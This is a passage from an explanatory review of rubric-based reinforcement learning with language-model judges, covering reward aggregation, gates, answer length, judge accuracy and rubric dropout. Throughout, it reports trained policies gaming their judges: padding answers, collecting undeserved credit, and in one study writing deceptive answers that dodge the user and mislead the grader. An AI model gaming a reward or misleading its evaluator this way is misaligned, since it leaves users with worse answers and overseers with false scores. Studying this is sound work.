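Rubrics helped weak judges most. Across judges of various sizes, the trained policies scored 0.250 to 0.279 when the judge had a rubric and 0.220 to 0.254 when it did not. The largest improvement, 0.047, came with a 7-billion-parameter judge, which produced the weakest policy without a rubric. This is useful because a small judge is much cheaper to run on hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

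In the main HealthBench results, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the final answers, so a policy that had learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly would look better than it was. HealthBench is also itself a rubric test, which may favor models trained on rubrics. Neither problem affects GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, and the gain there was smaller.

### One verdict per criterion, or one grade overall

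Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one grade. For the fever question, a judge using explicit aggregation answers four yes-or-no questions, and a line of code adds up the points. A judge using implicit aggregation decides how much each of the four criteria matters in this case and might give the answer 7 out of 10.

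Explicit scores are easier to inspect because the developer can see which criteria account for a rise in a policy's reward. Rao and Callison-Burch also recommend separate calls to the judge because a good impression on one criterion can otherwise influence the verdict on another. This requires one call per criterion instead of one per answer.

An implicit judge can respond to things that the list omits, so it may lower the grade because of the aspirin. It can also stop giving credit once an answer has covered what matters, so that advice about light clothing doesn't change a grade of 9. Under a weighted sum, that advice always adds 0.3 points.

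*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much this choice matters. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical prompts for 300 steps of GRPO, with eight rollouts per prompt. They kept the text of the criteria the same and changed how the verdicts became a reward. With a different language model as the grader, they then measured coverage, the HealthBench score on the criteria written for each conversation, and appropriateness, the score on the physician-consensus criteria, which they kept out of training.

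| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| All-or-nothing groups of criteria | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |

All trained rows are averages over three runs. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, including the one against burying the referral.

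Changing the weights did not help, which is consistent with their weak effect in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment. Asking the judge for one overall grade recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 points lost in appropriateness and also gave higher coverage than the sum.

It still scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the model before training. That model scored well partly because it wrote short, conservative answers, which also left out most of what the detailed criteria required. The drop also isn't only an artifact of the consensus criteria. No doctors graded the answers, but two language models compared them without seeing any rubric, and they preferred the model before training to the one trained on the weighted sum in 65.7% and 93.6% of cases.

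A test before training helps explain the result. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase. A policy can exploit such a reward without finding an unusual flaw in the judge.

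The advantage of a single grade depends on the subject. It appeared again in general dialogue, but in science, where criteria often require a full derivation, a single grade recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness. The paper suggests that a long list of demanding criteria is too much for the judge to assess at once.

### Longer answers meet more criteria

After training on the weighted sum, the model's answers were about four times as long as before. With a rubric, each additional paragraph is another chance to meet a criterion, even if the judge has no preference for length. This differs from the cause of length bias in reward models.

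*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined 4,000 pairs of prompts and training checkpoints. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had almost no relation to meeting criteria that require something to be absent. This correlation doesn't prove that the criteria caused the growth, but it is a reason to check how many criteria in a rubric an answer can meet just by adding text.

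It also makes a raw rubric score hard to interpret. An answer that is twice as long and scores five points higher may be more useful, or it may just mention more. Shorter answers aren't necessarily better. In the experiment above, halving the length limit shortened answers by 42% but raised appropriateness by only about one point. The policy that produced the shorter answers still earned the same points for minor details.

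Rubric rewards do not always produce longer answers. Rao and Callison-Burch trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with explicit aggregation on 321 prompts with detailed instructions, and each prompt had about seven criteria written by experts. They found no linear trend in answer length over 50 training batches. At the checkpoint that scored best on a separate set of 81 prompts, answers to those prompts were 33% shorter than before training (733 tokens, down from 1,097), and the average rubric score had risen from 0.756 to 0.795.

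The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. The *Autorubric* run lasted 50 steps instead of 300. Its model already met most of the criteria at the start, so it had fewer points to gain by writing more. Unlike a parent's question about a fever, its prompts specified what the answer should look like, and a rambling answer can break an instruction about format or style.

The improvement is also uncertain. The researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best checkpoint and to measure the gain, which tends to exaggerate it. When they generated new answers and used a different judge, the gain fell to 0.023 and was not statistically significant. The average score on the training prompts had started to decline by the fourth of five passes through the data. The run shows that a weighted sum doesn't have to lengthen answers, but it doesn't show that longer training on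 open medical questions would be safe.

### Gates: requiring the basics first

In a weighted sum, points from minor criteria can make up for failing a major one. A gate prevents this by giving the finer criteria no credit until the answer passes certain basic checks. In its simplest form,

reward = gate × weighted sum

where the gate is 1 if the answer passes every basic check and 0 otherwise.

The bicarbonate question shows why a developer might want one. The table applies the criteria and training weights of Gunjal and colleagues to two invented answers. The "full dose" answer works through the formula, notes how severe the case is and warns about rapid correction, but then recommends all 780 milliequivalents at once. The "short" answer recommends 150 over four hours and gives the reason in one sentence.

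| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (essential) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours (essential) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows each step, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Notes severe acidosis that calls for caution | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
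| Mentions the risk of rapid correction (pitfall) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The dangerous answer scores 0.55 and the safe one 0.49. If only the dose criterion is a gate, the dangerous answer scores 0 and the safe one keeps its 0.49. If every essential criterion is a gate, both score 0, because the safe answer omits the formula. The formula is useful to a student, but an answer can recommend safe treatment without it, so a label that works well as a weight can be too strict as a gate.

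*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives a more detailed rule for judges that award partial credit. The reward is zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly satisfies two or more of them. A second gate, for basic validity, sets the reward to zero for faults such as endless repetition or switching between languages, however good the content is. *CARE* (2026) can add constraints meant to prevent reward hacking, and an answer that violates any of them receives a reward of zero.

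Gates can also apply to only part of a rubric. If an answer recommends 780 and then explains clearly why doctors start with a partial dose, a weighted sum gives it credit for the explanation. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses this problem with a graph for each prompt that records which criteria depend on which others. The method reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisites probably failed. This is gentler than setting the whole reward to zero, but it requires a correct graph for every prompt.

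*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* avoids the graph by dividing the rubric into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Under a sum, becoming more likely to recommend fluids raises the expected reward by the same amount whatever else the answer contains. In an all-or-nothing group, the increase is multiplied by the probability that the answer meets the rest of the group. If the group has two other criteria and the policy meets each 90% of the time, independently, the multiplier is 0.81. If it meets one of them only 10% of the time, the multiplier is 0.09, so the policy gains little from recommending fluids more often until it learns the harder criterion.

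In the earlier table, grouping the criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. The paper's full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. On medical questions, the full method scored 36.8, which is not clearly better than the 36.7 from asking the judge for one overall grade on the original list. In science, it recovered 7.5 points, compared with at most 3.2 for the simpler methods.

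A strict gate can leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. Suppose an answer must meet six criteria to get any reward, and the policy meets each one half the time, independently. Only one answer in 64 passes, and all eight rollouts in a group fail 88% of the time. When the researchers merged the whole medical rubric into one group, about two thirds of the sampled groups received identical rewards, and coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups.

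*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a scheme that separates required criteria from bonuses and penalties but still gives partial credit for the required ones. An answer's score doesn't change when it misses a bonus or avoids a fault. This scheme preserves more differences between rollouts than a gate does, but bonuses can again make up for a missing requirement if their weights are large enough.

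A gate can also decide which rollouts enter training. In *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025), the main reward measures how well the policy's reasoning supports a reference answer, and the rubric is used only to reject groups of rollouts that fail basic checks. On the medical data of Gunjal and colleagues and on a paragraph-revision task, this worked better than adding rubric scores to the main reward. With the added scores, the policy in the revision task learned to leave the paragraph unchanged. With the gate, the share of rejected groups fell during training even though the policy received no points for passing.

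Gates increase the effect of the judge's errors. In the bicarbonate rubric, a wrong verdict on the optional criterion changes the reward by 0.3/5.3, or about 0.06. A wrong verdict on a gate can reduce an excellent answer's reward to zero or allow a dangerous one to be rewarded. If a rubric has three gates and the judge has an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing a good answer on each, that answer loses its whole reward 27% of the time. Gates are therefore safest when there are few of them and each is easy to check, such as whether the recommended dose is within a stated range.

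## How models learn to satisfy the judge instead of the task

If a judge credits any answer that mentions the right topic, the policy can learn to mention topics without saying anything useful about them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by researchers at the data company Scale AI, measured how much undeserved credit a policy gains this way. It also looked for cases where the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important. In the earlier fever example, crediting a paracetamol dose that the answer never gives would be a judge error, while the lack of a penalty for the aspirin advice would be a gap in the rubric.

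### One judge for training, three for checking

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in separate runs on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was a weighted sum of the judge's verdicts. They did each run twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model that costs much more to run. All other settings stayed the same.

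Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. The panel used the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge, but its grades were never part of the reward. If the training judge's score rises and the panel's does not, the rubric can't explain the difference, because both scores use it.

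To look for gaps in the rubrics, the researchers had the same panel of three models compare, without the rubric, pairs of answers from the trained policy and the untrained model. If the panel favours the trained policy when it uses the rubric but the untrained model when it doesn't, the rubric probably leaves out something that affects quality.

### The exploitation rate

Comparing average scores mixes what the policy could already do with what training has taught it. The researchers therefore looked only at criteria that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

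exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)

Here w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge has newly credited the criterion, and J is 1 if all three panel models mark it as unmet. Both are otherwise 0. Suppose an answer to the bicarbonate question newly earns credit for the dose (weight 1.0), the reason for a partial correction (0.7) and the severity of the case (0.3). If all three panel models mark only the reason as unmet, the rate is 0.7/2.0, or 35%. If only two of them did, the rate would be zero, because the measure is deliberately conservative.

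The rate can also rise without any new exploitation. For example, if random variation adds 4 points of undeserved credit between any two checkpoints and the policy makes 6 points of real progress, the rate is 40%. If real progress then slows to 2 points, the rate rises to 67%, although the judge is making no more mistakes than before. The rate is therefore best read together with the two judges' scores, because random credits disappear about as often as they appear and so can't keep pushing the training judge's score up.

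*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the fraction of all criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects, whether or not the credit is new. It also tracks how the gap between the two judges' scores changes during training, because a judge that is always a little too generous would produce a constant gap.

### Results with a weak and a strong judge

The table compares the two training judges. The first two rows are based on answers from the untrained model. In those rows, undeserved credit is the share of all verdicts in which the judge credited a criterion that most of the panel rejected. HealthBench scores are for the medical runs, which started at 21.4%.

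| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel (medicine / science) | 82.9% / 75.8% | 92.1% / 92.1% |
| Undeserved credit (medicine / science) | 10.3% / 19.8% | 4.8% / 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% |
| Best HealthBench score | 29.3% (step 200) | 31.9% (step 350) |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

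With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the policy improved at first, but most of the new credit it received late in training was undeserved. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. Random variation does not easily explain this divergence. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, its score and the panel's rose together, and the exploitation rate showed no upward trend.

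Results were similar on HealthBench, with a different grader and different rubrics. After step 200, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports 25%, but its scores work out to 19%.) The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain.

Larger policies exploited the weak judge about as much as the smaller one did. The researchers repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the larger models earned higher scores from the panel.

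### How a judge gives undeserved credit

Across the four main runs, the researchers collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel had rejected. GPT-5.4 described why each one was wrong, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the answer supplies only some of them. It might ask for a paracetamol dose and how often to repeat it, while the answer gives only the dose.
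- **Credit for something unstated (34.6%).** An answer recommends a partial bicarbonate dose without giving a reason, and the judge credits it with having explained the reason.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The criterion names a specific risk of correcting acidosis too quickly, and the judge accepts a general remark about side effects.

The grading instructions already require a criterion to fail if any part of it is missing. Yet the most common specific error, at 32.9% of all cases, was overlooking one of several required parts, so better instructions alone may not fix the problem. Splitting compound criteria would help only with this type of error.

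GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policies seem to have elicited more of the errors the judges were already making, without finding new kinds. However, GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, so it was explaining disagreements that involved its own judgments.

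### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. The researchers also propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and measure how probable those answers are for the same policy with and without the rubric:

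gap = average of [ ln p(answer | prompt) − ln p(answer | prompt and rubric) ]

The calculation uses the average log-probability per token. Suppose the typical probability of a token is 50% with the rubric and 40% without it. The gap is ln(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 45%, the gap shrinks to about −0.11. A gap near zero means the policy answers much as it would if it could see the rubric.

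This works as a target because a policy that can see the rubric follows it well. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel scored answers written with the rubric between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, compared with at most 0.38 for answers written without it.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. GPT-4o-mini's own score did not show when the panel's score peaked, since it kept its own peak until the end of training or close to it. Choosing the checkpoint by the gap instead of the judge's score brought only a modest improvement. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, across the three policy sizes, the checkpoint chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13% below the panel's peak, while the one chosen by the judge's score was 0.45% to 1.81% below it.

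The gap measures only how closely the policy's answers resemble rubric-guided ones, so it can't show what the rubric leaves out. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, but by then the policy's answers had a different problem.

### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel favoured the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models favoured the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

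| Rating without the rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The pattern was similar in the other three runs. Overall quality declined less with the stronger judge, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Even in the best case, science with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

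On HealthBench conversations, the same medical policy's rubric score rose by about ten points, but its overall rating without a rubric fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench scores can help show that a better judge reduces undeserved credit, but they can't show that the answers became better overall, because HealthBench also grades with a rubric.

The researchers suspect that the problem comes from the balance of the rubrics. About 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% depends on the answer being correct or avoiding a fault. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

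This explanation fits the data, but the researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to a causal test. It kept the criteria and changed only how verdicts were converted into a reward, and this change recovered part of the lost quality.

The ratings without a rubric also depend on their instructions. The panel models had to count false claims and give the lowest mark for factual correctness to any answer with five or more, regardless of length. They also had to score an answer that listed many items with several errors below a shorter one that was fully accurate. As the policy met more of the inclusion criteria for a prompt, its answers tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The lower factual rating may therefore largely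 reflect longer answers with a similar error rate. Additional false medical claims can still harm a patient, even though individual claims are about as reliable as before.

### How far to trust the panel

The exploitation rate treats a unanimous panel as correct, so the researchers compared the panel models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts. They used about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field and measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing the criteria an answer meets and those it fails. A perfect grader would score 100. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

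By this measure, GPT-OSS-120B is as good a grader as the panel. When the two disagree, there is no strong reason to assume the panel is right, so some of the 15–28% of new credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved. The difference between GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o-mini is also smaller when they are compared with the experts than with the panel. The expert check supports the finding that the weaker judge leads to more hacking, but it makes the exact percentages less certain. It used different prompts and answers by older GPT-4 models, so it measures general grading skill, not accuracy on the answers that training produced.

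Each configuration had only one training run, so the results don't show how much the curves would vary by chance. The runs with larger policies covered only medicine and the weak judge.

### Adding a known bias to a judge

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which weakness a policy exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL that adds one known bias to an otherwise unchanged judge:

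reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

One copy of Qwen3.5-27B produced the rubric score. Another checked for a chosen feature and set b to 1 if it was present. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, so they could see when the policy began to trade rubric score for the bonus.

Qwen3-4B was trained on health prompts and on prompts with detailed instructions, with a bonus for one feature, such as self-praise, in each run. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs and began between steps 68 and 478. On HealthBench, training without the bonus raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Because these two runs differed only in the bonus, they give more direct evidence of cause than a comparison of two different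 judges. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the scores of some affected policies barely fell, so a benchmark with its own judge can miss the damage.

Policies exploited a feature sooner if it already tended to occur in good answers. Early in training on health prompts, phrases of blessing were about as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and the policy began exploiting it only at step 460. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the real qualities it accompanies. The same order held for bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but the evidence is only six cases of hacking. If the pattern holds more widely, length and broad coverage should be among the first features a policy exploits, because they often accompany good answers.

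The environment can also be used to test methods for detecting hacking. An AI agent that compared answers and scores from different stages of training estimated when hacking began with an average error of 20 steps across the six runs. Monitors that inspected the policy's reasoning one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six. Detection would be harder in ordinary training because a real judge has many overlapping biases. The rubric score in CHERRL also comes from a language model, so it excludes the added bonus but may still reflect that model's own biases.

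### Judge size, accuracy and cost

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that using a larger judge is not enough to prevent reward hacking. They fine-tuned judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's scores, then trained policies against them. When the judges scored responses without reasoning first, every policy ended up with high rewards from its own judge and low scores from GPT-OSS-120B. Larger judges only delayed this and allowed the GPT-OSS-120B scores to peak higher. Giving the largest judge a rubric for each prompt improved its agreement with GPT-OSS-120B but did not prevent the hacking.

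GPT-OSS-120B gave high scores to policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring, but at least one of these policies earned its scores with deceptive answers. Liu and colleagues read about 100 of its answers and found that they all avoided the user's request and included text that misled the grader. The policy's answers also misled GPT-4.1, which chose them over a much stronger model's in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

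This matters for the Scale AI results because GPT-OSS-120B was the strong judge there, and the medical run lasted fewer than 500 steps. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then jumped. The two set-ups differ too much to compare steps directly, and Liu's policies trained against imitations of GPT-OSS-120B, not the model itself. Still, an exploitation rate that stays flat for a few hundred steps could rise later. Judges that reason also need a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train each policy and another 32 to run its judge.

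A much smaller judge can be useful if the developer doesn't ask it to write a verdict. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, on a small model's internal activations to predict whether GPT-4o would mark a criterion as met. They compared judges by their agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed set of science answers, again using macro-F1, and by the rubric score of a policy trained against each judge. The policy scored 0.232 before training.

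| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B model, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B model, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B model, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B model, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The judge with the best agreement produced the worst of the trained policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many rollouts nearly the same reward, leaving GRPO with little to compare. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this separately from accuracy by counting ties within each group of rollouts. If exactly seven of eight rollouts receive the same reward, 21 of the 28 pairs are tied. GRPO can still learn from that group, but only about the one answer with a different reward.

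The 1.7B probe took 2.3 hours to judge answers, compared with 25 hours for the 8B judge that wrote out verdicts. Total training time fell less, from 11.2 to 8.9 hours, because the policy still had to write its answers and update its weights. The quality comparison is less reliable because GPT-4o supplied both the labels for the probes and the final scores. If GPT-4o gives credit for merely mentioning a topic, a probe can learn to do the same, and the final scores won't show the error. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the policy trained with the 1.7B probe to the untrained model in 72 of 100 pairs. They did not compare the probe-trained policy with the one trained on written verdicts.

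On mathematics problems, researchers can check a policy's answers against a correct answer that is hidden from the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran this test with 12 combinations of small policies and judges. In one combination, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% during training, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Judges that were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled to a greater extent (a rank correlation of −0.69).

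A judge's size was a poor predictor of its resistance to hacking across model families. Three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters went 37%, 67% and 85% of the way from their initial error rate to accepting every wrong answer. The policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and each combination had only two to four runs, so this is weak evidence about larger systems. The findings don't necessarily conflict with the results for the probes, whose accuracy differed much less. A judge may need to be reasonably accurate to resist hacking, but beyond some point the spread of its scores may matter more than additional accuracy.

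### Whether compression explains reward hacking

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* offers a general explanation, the proxy compression hypothesis. What people want from an answer depends on many features, z, such as truthfulness, safety and tone. An evaluator reduces these to a score:

e = C(z)

The function C gives the same score to many different answers, so a valid argument and an invented one might both receive an 8. According to the hypothesis, this compression creates blind spots and optimization pushes the policy into them. The policy and the evaluator then adapt to each other in ways that preserve the blind spots.

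Scoring answers with a single number causes harm when a worse answer scores above a better one. Reducing quality to one number can't be the whole problem, because if a developer could rank every possible answer to a prompt, one number per answer could represent that ranking exactly. The Scale AI experiment used the same formula to turn both training judges' verdicts into one number. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B still cut the exploitation rate at the end of medical training from 65% to about 20%, so the accuracy of the verdicts made the difference.

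The survey uses "compression" more broadly, to include an evaluator's limited ability. In that sense GPT-4o-mini compresses more than GPT-OSS-120B, so the result fits the hypothesis. But nearly any grading error would then count as compression, which makes the hypothesis hard to disprove.

The hypothesis fits incomplete rubrics better. If a rubric has no criterion for false claims, an answer that contains them can score the same as one that doesn't. But even here, the method of combining evidence into a score matters. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one overall grade did less damage than a weighted sum, although both gave the policy a single number.

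The evidence for the other two forces is mixed. Hacking did grow as optimization continued, as the hypothesis predicts. But the judges in these experiments stayed fixed while the policies trained, so hacking can occur without mutual adaptation. The survey also uses the hypothesis to explain why hacking gets worse as models become more capable. The Scale AI runs don't show this, since the exploitation rate rose by about the same amount with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A direct test would keep the judge's verdicts fixed and vary how much of their detail reaches the policy, for example by giving it either a single total score or separate feedback on each criterion.

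## Changing the criteria and the judges during training

In the experiments described so far, the rubric and the judge stayed the same throughout training. But the policy's answers changed, so a rubric that separated good answers from bad ones at the start could stop doing so. Several recent methods change the criteria during training, test them for weaknesses before training, or change how they compute the reward from the judges' verdicts.

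### Why a fixed rubric loses force

A criterion that every rollout meets has no effect in GRPO. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) call such a criterion saturated. When they trained a model to write video scripts, more and more of the original criteria became saturated, most rapidly late in training.

A fixed rubric also can't list faults that appear only during training. The policy has time to find shortcuts, and when the criteria are generic, the same shortcut raises the reward on many prompts. *Rubric Dropout* gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which earns credit for good organization regardless of the answer's content.

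That paper reports training Qwen3-8B on medical prompts with a fixed rubric and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench. Sonnet's score for the answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. In a similar science run, the stronger judge's score for answers to ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. Late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

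### Hiding criteria at random

Rubric Dropout removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. All rollouts of a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise two identical answers could get different rewards. In the earlier fever example, removing the clothing criterion raises the short answer's score from 0.74 to 0.85 (1.7/2.0) and leaves the padded answer at 1.0, so padding adds less to the reward in that step.

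On average, hiding criteria doesn't change which answers the reward favours. Suppose an answer is 1 point ahead of its group's average and each criterion has a 50% chance of being kept. Its expected lead is 0.5 points regardless of which criteria the point came from, but the lead's standard deviation is 0.5 if it came from one criterion and 0.25 if it came from four worth 0.25 each. So the signal is noisier for an answer that relies on a single trick than for one that is better in several ways. The paper offers this as an intuition, not an established mechanism, and the calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

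The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's average scores over steps 400 to 600, after hacking had set in.

| Training data and policy size | Fixed rubric | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

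The medical gains could be chance. The researchers ran the 4B medical setting with 50% dropout twice, and the other run scored 23.1, about the same as the fixed rubric. The two runs differ by 3.1 points, more than any medical gain in the table. The 7-point science gain at 8B is harder to attribute to chance, although it comes from a single pair of runs.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the 8B science run with half the criteria hidden, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the fixed rubric. Stopping the fixed-rubric run at its peak of 67.5% would have given a policy that scored much higher than any of the late averages in the table. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't afford regular grading by a stronger judge and so don't know when to stop. It adds no judge calls, because GPT-4o-mini already grades the whole rubric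 in one call.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropout. If three criteria state the same requirement, independent dropout at 50% hides all three only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group together, so the requirement is hidden about half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six settings. The largest gain, in the 4B medical setting, shrinks to about 0.9 points if both runs of each method are included.

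### Writing new criteria from the current answers

Dropout never adds a criterion. Online rubric elicitation, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2025, does. Tian and colleagues describe it as updating a prompt's criteria from differences between responses, with filters that remove duplicates and criteria whose scores vary little. They object that methods of this kind can also discard criteria that are still useful. Their own method, RARE, replaces only saturated criteria:

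1. The policy writes eight rollouts of a prompt, and the judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, scores each on every criterion.
2. A criterion becomes eligible for replacement if all eight rollouts get full marks. A criterion that all eight fail stays, since the policy may still have to learn it.
3. GPT-5.4 compares the rollouts and writes up to three replacements about differences that the remaining criteria miss. Each replacement is worth as many points as the criterion it replaces.
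4. The judge scores the same rollouts on the new criteria, and GRPO uses these scores together with the retained ones.
5. The new rubric applies the next time the prompt comes up.

In one case, all eight scripts for a ghost story got full marks for including the requested elements. GPT-5.4 replaced that criterion with one about whether the ending explains the earlier events. One script kept full marks because its ending accounted for its clues. Another got zero because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained. Two others got partial credit.

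The table shows the reward calculation for these four scripts, assuming that they are the whole group, that the criterion is worth 2 points, and that two other criteria, also worth 2 points each, give every script 1 point.

| Script's ending | Old criterion | New criterion | Other criteria | Old reward | New reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the clues | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
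| Explains some of them | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Explains some of them | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Leaves them unexplained | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −1.41 |

Before the replacement, all four rewards were equal, so the group provided no learning signal for the policy. Afterwards, the rewards had a standard deviation of 0.12, and the update favoured the script with the coherent ending.

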